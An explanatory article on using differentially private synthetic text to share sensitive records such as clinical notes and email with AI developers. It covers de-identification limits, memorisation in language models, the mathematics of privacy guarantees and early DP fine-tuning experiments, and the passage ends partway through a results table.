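# Differentially private synthetic data as a way to share sensitive text with AI developers

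## Sensitive corpora, synthetic data and differential privacy

A differentially private synthetic corpus is artificial text generated from sensitive records, with a mathematical limit on how much any one person's records can affect the result. An organisation can share it to show what its records are like without releasing the records themselves. Researchers have worked on differentially private synthetic data for tables of numbers and categories for about two decades. The method for free text is much newer and depends on large language models.

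Suppose a hospital group holds 100,000 clinical notes about 20,000 patients. An AI developer wants the notes to train a model that drafts and summarises medical records, and to check whether that model makes dangerous mistakes. The group could delete the names and share the notes, or it could generate synthetic notes and share those instead. The dispute is over how much of the developer's work the synthetic notes could support, from training the largest models to safety testing, and what they might still reveal about the patients.

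Banks that hold customers' conversations with support assistants are in a similar position, as are companies that run chatbots and email services. Developers want this text partly because they are running short of public human writing, and partly because public data often differs from what real users produce. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field mostly by Google researchers, gives the example of contractors paid to talk to an AI assistant, who speak more clearly and censor themselves more than real users do. Clinical notes are also attractive because they show how doctors treat and document patients over years, and general web text contains little of that.

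Sharing the original data can lead to lawsuits. In *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, Van Alstin reports a class action against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio. The suit alleges that the hospital let Abridge, a vendor of software that records and transcribes appointments, take recordings offsite and use them to improve its products.

### Why removing names is not enough

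HIPAA, the US health privacy law, allows a hospital to share notes after de-identification. The usual method, called Safe Harbor, is to delete 18 categories of identifier, such as names and birth dates. Doing this by hand for 100,000 notes is impractical, so hospitals use software, but its accuracy varies. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a result in which a neural network trained on one standard set of annotated notes found only 39% of the names in nursing notes from elsewhere, while simple dictionary tools found 97%.

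Even if the software removes every standard identifier, the rest of the note can still identify the patient. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) notes that in children's cancer care, the name of a specialist facility, a rare diagnosis and a date of service can together identify such a record.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, measured how much de-identified notes still reveal, using 222,949 notes about 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a New York hospital. They ran a standard de-identification program over the notes, then trained a language model on the result to predict six facts about each patient or visit: sex, borough, year, month, the income level of the area and the type of insurance. The model predicted sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time. On a scale where 50 is guesswork and 100 is perfect, its predictions of borough scored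 78 on the de-identified notes and 83 on the originals, so deleting the identifiers removed little of the information about where patients lived. Predictions of borough from the diagnosis alone scored 59.

They then used the predictions to look patients up in a database. The best version of the attack picked the right person 0.34% of the time, about 37 times as often as an attacker who always guessed the most common answer for each fact. At that rate, the hospital group's release would expose about 68 of its 20,000 patients. This figure assumes the attacker has a database of the whole patient population, which few people have. In other ways, the figure is probably too low. The attacker chose at random among the matching patients and consulted no other sources, and the language model was BERT, which dates from 2018 and is tiny by present standards.

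Current models can search for people's identities themselves. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave profiles drawn from 33 interviews with scientists to an AI agent with web search. The AI company Anthropic had published the interviews after partial redaction. The agent named 11 people, and the researchers, checking by hand, judged nine of the names correct but could not be certain. In their wider experiments, running the agent cost between one and four dollars a profile.

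### Synthetic text and memorisation

Some synthetic text is made without real records. The developer could ask a general-purpose model to write 100,000 discharge summaries, or pay nurses to invent them. Neither method can reveal anything about the hospital group's patients, because neither uses their notes. But the results may not look much like these hospitals' notes, and the developer has no good way to check without the real ones. Ponomareva and colleagues distinguish such data from synthetic data that draws on real records, for instance by fine-tuning a language model on the notes (training an existing model further) and then sampling new notes from it. The second approach can match the originals far better, but it is unclear what the model has retained from them.

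Language models memorise specific passages of their training text, which a user can later extract, sometimes word for word. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, a publicly available model, on 378,035 identifiable notes from 26,948 patients of small family practices. They then prompted it with what an appointment reminder might show: the patient's name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor and clinic. In 95.9% of cases, the model's note contained at least 30 consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) copied from that patient's real notes. Those outputs drew on 2.8 different notes on average, so details of one visit brought up text from others. The outputs also revealed sensitive diagnoses, most reliably HIV and abortion. The model did much worse for a matched set of patients whose notes were not in the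 training data, so the leak came mainly from training rather than from guesses based on the prompt.

Some of this copying is harmless, since 36% of the copied tokens were template text such as "negative for chest pain". When the prompt contained only public facts such as age, marital status and occupation, the model recovered diagnoses no better than chance. Ronaghi and colleagues also chose conditions that favour leakage, leaving names in the training notes and including only patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis. They present the result as proof that such leaks can happen and make no claim about how common they are.

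A hospital that publishes synthetic notes would not prompt the generator with patients' names, so it matters what personal details the model produces without them. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) sorts memorised personal details by the prompt that elicits them: the text that preceded them in training, the person's name, or a generic request that mentions nobody. Sampling a synthetic corpus amounts to making a generic request thousands of times. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes a very similar experiment, in which researchers prompted GPT-J-6B, an older open model, with a blank email header 5,000 times. The replies contained 374 distinct addresses from the Enron emails in the model's training data. The researchers checked each address against that data because a model can also produce plausible addresses that don't exist.

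Fine-tuning a model on even a small collection of records can expose the people in it. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned models on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven health system and found 3,192 pieces of legally protected health information in their output. Larger generators are likely to leak more. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, tested six related models on 483 real email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. The smallest model completed 2.7% of them exactly, and the largest completed 13.6%.

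Synthetic text can still reveal private information. A filter could search the generated notes for copied passages, but it would miss a diagnosis that the model had reworded. The hospital group needs to limit how much each patient's records can influence the generator's entire output.

### The definition of differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) is such a limit. *Protecting users with differentially private synthetic training data* (Kurakin and Ponomareva, 2024) explains it by comparing a process's output with and without one person's data in the input. The process is private if the output is very similar in both cases. For the hospital group, the process is every step from the real notes to the finished corpus, and it has to involve chance, usually through deliberately added noise. The same notes could therefore yield many different corpora, each with some probability, and DP limits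 how much one patient's data can change those probabilities.

Let M be the process, and let D and D′ be two neighbouring datasets, meaning two sets of notes that are identical except that one of them includes a certain patient and the other does not. M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

S can be any outcome someone might worry about, such as "the corpus contains a sentence linking this woman to her HIV diagnosis". The inequality caps the probability of that outcome with her notes in the input at e^ε times its probability without them, plus δ. Because the inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped, her notes cannot make an outcome much less likely either. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy, but if both were zero, nobody's notes would affect the corpus and it would be useless. Recent work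 on synthetic text often uses an ε of up to 10.

The second number, δ, is a small allowance for outcomes that break the e^ε limit. Ponomareva and colleagues advise setting it below 1/n, where n is the number of people protected, and suggest 1/n^1.1. For 20,000 patients, that is about 1 in 54,000.

The definition does not depend on what an attacker knows, so the limit holds even against someone who has every other patient's notes, unlimited computing power and any outside database, including ones that do not exist yet. De-identification offers no comparable guarantee, because its safety depends on what else people can find out. The drawback is that the differentially private process must add enough noise to hide the most unusual patient in the collection, even if no attacker ever tries to find them.

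The definition of differential privacy compares datasets with and without one "privacy unit", which the hospital group has to define. If the unit is a single note, the guarantee covers each note separately. This suits medicine poorly because doctors copy text from one visit's notes to the next. Ronaghi and colleagues found that 37.5% of the memorised passages that were both revealing and specific to one patient occurred in more than one of that patient's notes. A patient with five notes, each protected at ε = 1, is protected as a person only at ε = 5, with a larger δ. Making the patient the unit fixes this, but requires more noise or leaves less usable text.

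The group might also want to protect each hospital as a whole, so that the corpus reveals nothing about any one hospital's practices. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, fine-tuning a language model under DP typically takes tens of thousands of units, so the group's 20,000 patients may be enough, but its twelve hospitals are far too few. Email and chat are also difficult to protect because one thread can contain the secrets of everyone who took part. If the data holder counts each message as belonging only to its sender, the guarantee may not cover what other people wrote about the recipient. Even a patient-level guarantee protects a patient number in a database rather than a person, so someone with two numbers gets about half the protection.

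**Composition.** Privacy losses add up across releases, which is why people speak of a privacy budget. If the group releases a corpus at ε = 4 and next year makes another from the same patients at ε = 4, the combined guarantee is ε = 8, and the δs add as well. If the second corpus uses entirely different patients, the figure stays at 4. Simple addition often overstates the loss for a process with many small steps, such as training a model. A thousand steps at ε = 0.01 each add up to 10, but a sharper theorem lowers the total to about 1.8 if δ increases by one in a million.

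**Post-processing** a DP output, which means computing anything from it without going back to the original records, preserves the DP guarantee with the same ε and δ. The developer can train ten models on the synthetic notes, publish the models, and delete or rewrite half the corpus without weakening the patients' guarantee. The condition is easy to break by accident. If hospital staff generate ten candidate corpora and choose the one that most resembles the real notes, they have used the real notes again and must count that choice against the privacy budget.

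### From records to release

Before generating any text, staff link each note to a patient and cap the number of notes per patient, since the noise must be large enough to hide the biggest contribution any patient can make. A cap of one note gives the simplest guarantee but discards 80,000 of the 100,000 notes. A higher cap keeps more text but requires more careful privacy accounting. Deleting names and other identifiers at this stage is still worthwhile, because DP at the ε values people use for text can allow some leakage.

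The next step is generation under DP, either by fine-tuning a model on the notes with noise added in the training steps or by using the notes only to guide a model that never trains on them. Staff then audit the result. They might plant invented records, known as canaries, among the real notes before generation and check whether traces of them appear in the synthetic text, or test whether an attacker could tell which patients were in the source. An audit can catch mistakes, but it cannot prove that a corpus is safe. For example, Ponomareva and colleagues warn that much training software shuffles records in a way that the usual privacy calculation does not assume, and that the true ε can then be up to four times the reported one.

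If the audit finds nothing alarming, the group releases the corpus along with its ε, δ, privacy unit and any compromises made in producing it. The group can delete the generator or restrict access to it, so that attackers have only a fixed text to study. The developer can read the notes, label them, train on them and build tests from them, which is hard to do with records nobody may look at. Both sides should keep track of where the corpus goes, and the group needs a running total of the privacy budget used in case it wants to make another corpus.

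The developer could instead train its final model on the real notes under DP. This is technically easier because training a model for one task requires less from the data than producing a corpus for unforeseen uses, but each new model then needs its own expensive private training run. Controlled access to the raw notes preserves all their detail but puts no mathematical limit on what a model retains. Ronaghi and colleagues worked under a data use agreement, in a secure computing environment that no clinical text ever left, and the model they trained there still reproduced its patients' notes.

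## What the mathematics guarantees and what it rules out

Differential privacy limits how much one patient's notes can change the probabilities of different synthetic corpora. A hospital board deciding whether to release a corpus will want a limit on what a reader could learn from it about a particular patient. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief given new evidence, converts the first limit into the second.

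### From ε to an attacker's belief

Suppose an attacker suspects that the hospital group used a certain woman's notes, and puts the probability at p before seeing the corpus. The odds are then p to 1 − p. After reading the corpus, the attacker should multiply those odds by a likelihood ratio: the probability that the process would produce this corpus with her notes in the input, divided by the probability without them. When δ = 0, DP caps that ratio at e^ε, so the attacker's revised belief can be no higher than

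p × e^ε / (1 − p + p × e^ε).

An attacker who starts out 50% confident that a particular record was in the original data can reach at most 73% confidence at ε = 1, 95% at ε = 3 and 99.995% at ε = 10. For an attacker who starts at 1%, the limits are 2.7%, 17% and 99.6%. The limit depends heavily on the starting confidence when ε is small, but hardly at all when ε is 10. If δ is above zero, an attacker can exceed these limits in rare cases.

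The formula concerns whether her notes were in the collection, but most people worry more about what their notes contain. Swapping notes that mention HIV for notes that don't is the same as removing one record and adding another, so an attacker's odds can change by a factor of as much as e^(2ε). Ponomareva and colleagues therefore treat a guarantee for replacing a record as about twice as strong as one for adding or removing a record. Under the add-or-remove guarantee at ε = 1, an attacker who thought she had a 1% chance of having HIV could raise that estimate to as much as 6.9%.

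At ε = 10, the definition by itself guarantees very little. A machine that reports whether a particular woman was a patient, and gives the wrong answer about once in every 22,000 times, satisfies DP with ε = 10 and δ = 0, although nobody would call it private. Data holders who choose such values are relying on how their particular process usually behaves, which ε doesn't measure.

### Why a large ε can still protect people

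Most generators get their privacy from Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve. At ε = 10 and δ = 0.00001, the noise has a standard deviation of half the largest contribution that one patient can make. When the woman's notes are in the input, the logarithm of the attacker's likelihood ratio also follows a bell curve, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. A typical output therefore multiplies the attacker's odds by e², or about 7.4, which raises a 1% suspicion to 7%, far below the ceiling of 99.6%. The reported ε describes a much rarer output, one that multiplies the odds by e^10. That requires noise four standard deviations from its mean, which occurs about three times in 100,000.

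Jinshuo Dong, Aaron Roth and Weijie Su built a definition on this picture, called Gaussian differential privacy, with a single parameter, μ. A process satisfies it if telling whether someone's record was in the input is at least as hard as telling whether a single random number came from a bell curve centred at 0 or one centred at μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. The noise in the example has μ = 2, so an attacker who starts with a 50% chance of guessing correctly and makes the best possible use of the output will guess correctly 84% of the time. Adding noise in thousands of training steps has much the same effect as adding Gaussian noise once, so the picture also approximately describes fine-tuned generators.

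| ε | Highest belief from 50% (δ = 0) | Highest belief from 1% (δ = 0) | Best attacker's accuracy from 50%, Gaussian noise (δ = 0.00001) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% | 55% |
| 3 | 95% | 17% | 64% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.6% | 84% |

An attacker may want to learn more than whether a person's record was used. In *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) proved one bound for three other attacks: picking out a person's record, guessing a fact about the person, and rebuilding all or part of the record. The bound uses a trade-off curve, f, where f(α) is the smallest fraction of people whose records were used that an attacker can miss while wrongly flagging a fraction α of people whose records were not used. For each attack, the chance of success is at most 1 − f(b), where b is the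 chance of success without seeing the output.

Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of guessing some fact about the woman without help. If we know only that ε = 10 and δ = 0.00001, the bound allows the attacker to succeed more than 99.99% of the time. Using the full privacy curve for Gaussian noise lowers the bound to 37%. A 37% chance is still a serious risk for a sensitive fact, though the bound assumes an attacker who already has everyone else's notes.

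The same gap appears in real releases. The US Census Bureau published state-level data from the 2020 census at ε = 10.6. Kulynych and colleagues report that, under a standard conversion, the most an attacker could gain over guessing is more than 99 percentage points. A more careful conversion gives 73, and theirs gives 52. *Making Privacy Guarantees Meaningful in Synthetic Data*, an article from SYNTHIA, the European health-data project that supported the work, gives a case where the figure falls from 99% to 26%. It adds that in tests an ε as high as 100 often limits practical attacks well. The mathematics doesn't guarantee that protection, so evidence for it has to come from attacks and audits on each release.

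Loose conversions also lead data holders who aim for a fixed level of risk to add more noise than necessary. Kulynych and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to tell positive from negative sentences, and allowed an attacker to gain at most 15 percentage points. Their calculation permitted less noise than the older one, and accuracy rose from 52% to 70%. They also warn that an organisation could abuse the method by assuming an attacker with almost no prior knowledge, which can make a release look safer than it is.

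### The privacy unit in hard cases

All these figures describe the protection of a single privacy unit. If the hospital group makes each note a unit and reports ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, a patient with ten notes is a group of ten units. *Training Differentially Private Ad Prediction Models with Semi-Sensitive Features* (2024) gives the usual rule for a group of k units, under which ε becomes kε and δ grows by a factor of (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1). For this patient, ε is 10 and δ grows nearly 13,000-fold to 0.13, which is too large an allowance for failure to provide a meaningful guarantee.

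The rule is pessimistic because it covers every possible process. If the process adds Gaussian noise to a single set of totals, an exact calculation gives a δ of about 0.004 at ε = 10. But the best attacker's accuracy still rises from 55% for a patient with one note to 91% for a patient with ten. A per-note guarantee therefore gives the least protection to patients with the most notes, who are often the sickest.

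Making the patient the unit solves this problem, but email has no such simple fix. *It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a message in which Alice hopes Bob's recovery from surgery is going well. If the data holder counts the message as Alice's alone, the privacy guarantee for Bob doesn't cover it. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes a harder case from the emails of Enron, the collapsed energy company. An employee had sent his wife's social security number to a colleague to arrange insurance, though his wife neither wrote nor received the message and didn't work at Enron.

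Chatbot logs can contain secrets that belong to no individual user. Suppose 300 employees paste the same confidential product plan into a chatbot, and its operator generates a synthetic corpus with ε = 1 for each user. Each employee gets the promised protection, but removing the plan would mean changing 300 users' data. The limit on the odds for the plan is therefore e^300, which is too large to offer any real protection, and the generator may well reproduce the plan as it would a popular topic. The operator could make each company the privacy unit if accounts show who works where, but the usual methods would then need data from tens of thousands of companies. The guarantee weakens less when a small group shares a secret. If five relatives each mention one family member's illness, the guarantee for that illness is about ε = 5.

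### Does language divide into one person's records?

Brown and colleagues argue that cases like these are normal, because people use language to tell each other things. Suppose Alice tells Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob asks her who will have custody of the children, and later tells Charlie the news. If the data holder deletes everything Alice wrote, Bob's question still reveals the divorce. If it deletes her whole conversation with Bob, his message to Charlie remains. DP can protect Alice no better than deleting her data would, and here neither deletion would keep the divorce secret.

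Changing the unit that differential privacy (DP) protects doesn't make the guarantee reliable for secrets in text. Words and sentences are too small, since removing one rarely removes a secret. With larger groups, the guarantee weakens as more people learn a secret, even though the secret may be just as sensitive. For example, more than 300 journalists corresponded about the Panama Papers, a leak of documents on offshore companies, for over a year before they published anything. Ideally, DP would protect each secret wherever it appears, but then someone would have to decide where every secret begins and ends, and much of the appeal of DP is that nobody has to. Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models on text that people explicitly produced for public use.

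This argument is stronger for some collections than for others. Brown and colleagues accept that DP works well for search histories, and for data in which each person contributes a record about themselves. Clinical notes come fairly close to this, because hospitals file them by patient, whoever wrote them. But the family history in a daughter's file may record her mother's Huntington's disease, and the mother's guarantee covers only her own file.

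Ganesh and colleagues offer a partial reply with their multi-attribution model, in which each message has a list of the people it belongs to, such as the sender and all recipients. Two datasets are neighbours if they have the same lists and differ only in the contents of messages that list one particular person. The guarantee therefore covers a secret even if it appears in every email that person sent or received.

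To achieve this, the data holder must select messages so that no person appears in more than k of them. This is easy if each message has one owner. When messages have several owners, finding the largest possible selection is NP-hard, which means no known method solves it efficiently in every case. Ganesh and colleagues instead sort the messages by how many people each one lists, then go down the list and keep each message unless it would take someone over the limit. They tested this on the abstracts of 1.9 million research papers, treating each paper's authors as the people to protect. At a limit of two papers per author, this method kept 370,019 papers, almost 99% as many as the best possible selection.

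That was still only about a fifth of the collection, and it was biased because the shortcut selects papers with few authors first. A model trained on this selection did noticeably worse than one trained on a random selection of the same size, a loss comparable to dividing ε by at least 1.4. Applied to a company's email, the shortcut would tend to drop group discussions, which may be what the developer most wants to see.

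Shared ownership also makes it harder to use newer training methods that need less noise. Some of them divide the users into groups and train on one group at a time. *Privacy Amplification for BandMF via b-Min-Sep Subsampling* (2026) gives a simple example in which every pair of users shares one message. Only messages between people in the same group are usable, so with ten equal groups, about 90% of the messages go unused.

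The multi-attribution model meets Brown and colleagues' objection when the people who need protection took part in the conversation. It doesn't protect Alice when Bob writes to Charlie about her, because the address lines don't name her. A data holder could search the text for names and add those people to the lists. However, the proof requires that the selection not depend on what the messages say, so using such a search would need its own privacy analysis. The model also protects only the contents of messages and treats the record of who wrote to whom as fixed. A stronger definition protects that record too, but Ganesh and colleagues judge that current methods for it would not scale even to modest language models.

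### What other people's records reveal

DP also lets readers draw conclusions about a person from general patterns, which are the reason for sharing medical text. For example, synthetic notes might show that 60% of patients who worked at a certain quarry and have a chronic cough have silicosis, a lung disease caused by breathing dust. A reader whose neighbour worked there and coughs might then raise their estimate that the neighbour has silicosis from 1% to 60%, even though the neighbour may never have visited any of the hospitals. Under DP this is not a breach, because the neighbour's own notes made little or no difference to the corpus.

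The starting belief p in the earlier formula therefore already includes whatever can be learned from everyone else's notes. Those notes account for the reader's jump from 1% to 60%, and ε limits only what the neighbour's own notes could add. A faithful DP corpus would also preserve the weak link between diagnosis and borough in the New York notes. If a hospital thinks a pattern is too sensitive to publish, perhaps because it would embarrass a small town or a single clinic, it has to remove the subject before generating anything or protect the town or clinic as a unit.

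### Why fake records are harder than statistics

Ullman and Vadhan (2020), in *PCPs and the Hardness of Generating Synthetic Data*, proved that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no fast method can turn every sensitive collection into a private synthetic one with the same basic statistics. Their result concerns tables in which each row is a person and each column is a yes-or-no fact. The statistics are the fractions of people with each combination of answers to each pair of columns, such as smokers without asthma. These are the simplest statistics that show any relationship between facts.

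Ullman and Vadhan show that fast, differentially private algorithms cannot always produce accurate synthetic data, even for a simple table with one row per person and yes-or-no columns. Their result assumes that one-way functions exist. A computer can evaluate these functions quickly but cannot feasibly reverse them, and most of cryptography depends on them. Under this assumption, no differentially private algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the table's size, can match the statistics for all pairs of columns to within a certain fixed error on every such table. Adding more people doesn't help, as long as their number is polynomial in the number of columns. Any fast algorithm that does match the statistics must, on some tables, copy a real row into its output.

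The proof builds a table that is hard to imitate. Each row contains a random message with a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. The row encodes the message and signature so that checking a few columns at a time is enough to verify them. If a synthetic table matches the pair statistics, at least one of its rows must pass most of these checks, and that row decodes to a message with a valid signature. If that message was in the original table, the algorithm has exposed someone's row. Otherwise, it has forged a signature, which one-way functions make infeasible.

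The data holder can easily publish the statistics privately by counting each combination, adding noise and releasing the counts. It is harder to generate whole rows that agree with all the counts at once. A developer who only needs to know how often certain complaints occur together is therefore better off asking for noisy counts. Blum and colleagues had shown earlier that private synthetic data can match an enormous number of statistics given exponential computing time, so the obstacle for these tables is computing time rather than privacy.

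Ullman and Vadhan's theorem assumes only that polynomial-time attacks on one-way functions fail, so it would still hold if someone found attacks that were faster than exponential time but far slower than polynomial time. If one-way functions turned out not to exist, the theorem would lose its support, and so would much of the encryption that protects the original records. A fast algorithm for every NP problem would mean that one-way functions don't exist, but P versus NP is still open.

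Ullman and Vadhan also remark that, under a stronger assumption about problems on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), generating private synthetic data would take almost exponential time. This claim is more fragile because it relies on signatures that an algorithm could break by solving those lattice problems in well under exponential time, even if the algorithm took longer than polynomial time.

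A method that worked for all text would also work for tables written out as text, so the theorem applies to clinical notes in the worst case. But that worst case involves tables of encrypted signatures, while real hospital records have regularities that an algorithm can exploit. Practical methods for tables exploit them by measuring a limited set of statistics, adding noise, and fitting a model to the results. These methods offer little or no proof of accuracy, but according to Ponomareva and colleagues, they often beat the methods that do come with proofs, many of which cannot run on realistic datasets. Text generators have a further advantage because they start with a language model that has already learned grammar and a good deal of medicine from public sources, so the private notes are needed only to adjust it.

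Another limit applies regardless of computing power. The overall error in synthetic data can be measured by how far the synthetic records would have to move to match the real ones. If each record consists of d numbers, this error shrinks in the worst case only in proportion to 1/n^(1/d), where n is the number of records. Halving it takes four times as many records when d is 2, and 1,024 times as many when d is 10. For numerical representations of text, d is often in the hundreds. Ponomareva and colleagues note that the limit is milder when the data vary in only a few ways, so a collection of routine discharge summaries should be easier to imitate than a general archive of email.

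### Rare cases and the noise that hides them

Useful information about rare cases may depend on individual patients. Vitaly Feldman made this argument about machine learning in general in 2020, and Brown and colleagues cite it as a reason models memorise. Many kinds of data have a long tail of types that are each rare but together make up a sizeable share of cases. When the data contain only one example of something, a learning algorithm cannot determine whether it belongs to a small group that will appear again or is an outlier that won't. Feldman showed that, on such data, the most accurate algorithm has to fit these single examples anyway, which means memorising them because nothing else in the data supports them.

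Suppose 400 conditions each affect one patient in 20,000. In the hospital group's collection of 20,000 patients, about 147 of these conditions will appear in exactly one patient. Those 147 will account for about 0.7% of future patients. A model that ignored every condition it had seen only once could do badly on all of those patients.

Differential privacy (DP) prevents the memorisation needed to reliably reproduce a detail found in only one person's records. If a synthetic corpus generated without one woman's notes has a 0.1% chance of describing her reaction to a drug, then at ε = 1 including her notes raises that chance to at most about 0.27%. The developer will almost certainly not learn of the reaction from this corpus, even if her case is the most important in the collection.

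Feldman's argument applies to models that learn only from the collection. A language model trained on medical textbooks may already be able to write about most of the 147 conditions without using patient records. But it can't supply information that nobody has published, such as a new side effect or an unusual kind of error in one hospital's notes.

How common a pattern must be to survive depends on the amount of noise. Some generators let the private records vote, over several rounds, on text that a language model has written. Suppose there are ten rounds, each patient casts one vote per round, and the group wants a total of ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. For a single round, the classical formula for the standard deviation of Gaussian noise is

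σ = √(2 × ln(1.25/δ)) / ε,

which gives 4.8 votes. Ten rounds on the same patients need noise that is √10 times larger in each round, or about 15 votes. The proof of the formula strictly covers only values of ε below 1, and an exact calculation gives about 12, but the difference hardly matters here.

Suppose 5,000 notes describe chest pain and five describe an unusual drug reaction, all from different patients. Noise with a standard deviation of about 15 votes typically changes the chest pain count by about 0.3%. The same noise is about three times the reaction's true count, so the reaction's noisy count will be below zero in 37% of rounds. The generator also has to ignore patterns that seem popular only by chance. If it requires a count of at least three standard deviations, or 46 votes, a pattern that appears in no notes will pass about once in 740 tries, and the reaction will pass about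 once in 270. Averaging the same count over all ten rounds still leaves noise of 4.8 votes, about the size of the reaction's true count.

The amount of noise doesn't depend on how many patients there are. If the group collected notes from 100 times as many people and the reaction were equally common among them, the reaction would get 500 votes and easily survive the noise. Large collections can therefore preserve patterns that are rare as a percentage, as long as enough people share them.

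The group could also accept a higher ε. At ε = 10, the exact calculation gives noise of only 1.6 votes per round, and the five-patient reaction passes the three-standard-deviation test slightly more than half the time. A reaction in one patient's notes passes about once in 110 tries, nearly seven times as often as one that appears in no patient's notes.

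## Experiments with privately fine-tuned text generators

The hospital group could build its generator by DP fine-tuning. It would train a public language model further on the patients' notes, limiting each note's influence and adding noise at every step. After training, the group can sample as many synthetic notes as it likes without using more of its privacy budget.

### How DP-SGD works

Nearly all DP fine-tuning uses differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) or a close variant. Martín Abadi and colleagues published the standard version in 2016. The training software repeats these steps, often thousands of times:

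1. Pick a random batch of notes.
2. Compute a gradient for each note separately. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each trainable parameter, that shows how the model's prediction error on the note would change if that parameter increased slightly.
3. Clip each gradient. If its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds a limit C, shrink the whole list until the length equals C.
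4. Add the clipped gradients together, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the total.
5. Divide by the batch size and move the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the error.

If θ is the list of parameters, B the batch size, gᵢ the gradient for note i, and η a number that sets the size of the step, each update is

θ ← θ − (η / B) × (Σ gᵢ × min(1, C / ‖gᵢ‖) + noise).

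Clipping ensures that adding or removing one note changes the total by at most C, which determines how much noise is needed to hide that note. A separate calculation adds up the privacy loss over all the steps. Using random batches lowers this total, since a note that has only a small chance of being in each batch is harder to detect. In practice, staff choose ε and δ first and work backwards to find σ.

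Suppose a group keeps one note from each of its 20,000 patients and trains for 1,000 steps at ε = 3 and δ = 0.00001. With batches of 1,000 notes, the noise multiplier σ must be roughly 2.3. With batches of 100, σ falls to about 0.7, but the noise is averaged over a tenth as many notes, so there is about three times as much noise per note. This is why DP fine-tuning needs large batches. A larger collection also reduces the noise. With 200,000 patients and batches of 1,000, σ would again be about 0.7, less than a third of its value with 20,000 patients, for the same amount of computing.

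### The first working recipe

A corpus is more useful if each text has a label, such as a diagnosis or a star rating. Researchers therefore add the label to each real text as a prefix during training. To generate the corpus, they give the model a prefix and let it write the rest, choosing prefixes in whatever proportions they want. If they copy the proportions of the real collection, they also need to add a little noise to them, because those proportions come from private records.

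In *Synthetic Text Generation with Differential Privacy*, Yue, Inan and colleagues (2022) showed that this simple approach could produce useful text. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-2 on 1.9 million Yelp reviews at ε = 4, adding a prefix such as "Business Type: Bar | Review Stars: 5.0" to each review. They then sampled 100,000 synthetic reviews and trained a classifier on them to predict star ratings. The classifier correctly predicted the ratings of 69.4% of real reviews when trained on text from the largest generator, and 66.6% when trained on text from the smallest. A classifier trained on all the real reviews scored 73.3%. When the largest generator was trained without privacy protection, the classifier trained on its text scored 70.9%, so the noise accounted for 1.5 of the 3.9 points lost.

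The results were worse on a million pieces of feedback from Microsoft's customers. Accuracy at predicting an attribute with 45 possible values fell from 71.6% with real feedback to 53.6% with DP synthetic feedback. Here too, privacy protection caused little of the loss, since the same generator without DP scored only 55.8%. Yue and colleagues attribute the worse results to the smaller dataset and the large number of classes, some of which had few examples.

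Researchers also tested how common a subject must be to appear in the synthetic data, by adding invented reviews that mentioned Van Gogh paintings in a restaurant. When 100 of the 1.9 million training reviews mentioned the paintings, none of the DP synthetic reviews did. When 1,000 training reviews mentioned them, 10 synthetic reviews did, and when 10,000 did, 32,271 synthetic reviews did, about three times too many. The generator can therefore lose rare subjects and also distort how often common ones appear.

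Yue and colleagues planted five canaries containing details such as a street address in the training data, with 100 copies of each. Without DP, four of the five appeared in the synthetic reviews, and with DP none did. The DP model had still learned something about them, because it ranked the planted details 969th on average among 10,000 similar alternatives, compared with 3,926th when there was only one copy of each.

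### Training fewer parameters

DP fine-tuning protects only the records used in that step. If the same records were already in the original model's public training data, the guarantee does not protect them, and the test scores may be too high. Kurakin, Ponomareva and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing large-language models to generate private synthetic text*, pointed out that GPT-2's training data included 36,188 pages from Yelp's website and 183,080 from IMDB, a film site whose reviews other researchers had treated as private.

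To avoid this, they trained their own model with 8 billion parameters, after cutting from its public training data every passage of 50 or more tokens that also appeared in their test collections. They then fine-tuned it on film reviews from IMDB, business reviews from Yelp, and news articles from a collection called AG News. They compared three methods:

- **Full fine-tuning** changes all 8 billion parameters.
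- **LoRA** (low-rank adaptation) freezes the model's weight matrices and adds to each one the product of two much smaller matrices. Only the small matrices change in training, which in this case meant about 20 million parameters.
- **Prompt tuning** freezes the whole model and trains about 41,000 numbers that sit in front of the input, like an instruction written in numbers instead of words.

Kurakin and colleagues trained a BERT-based classifier on each synthetic corpus, either to tell positive reviews from negative ones or to sort news articles by topic. The table shows each classifier's accuracy on real text. The column for real text gives the accuracy of classifiers trained directly on the private records with DP-SGD. An ε of ∞ means no privacy protection.

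| Collection | ε | Real text | Synthetic, full fine-tuning | Synthetic, prompt tuning | Synthetic, LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDB | ∞ | 93.7% | 93.2% | 92.0% | 91.6% |
| IMDB | 10 | 90.6% | 84.0% | 90.7% | 91.3% |
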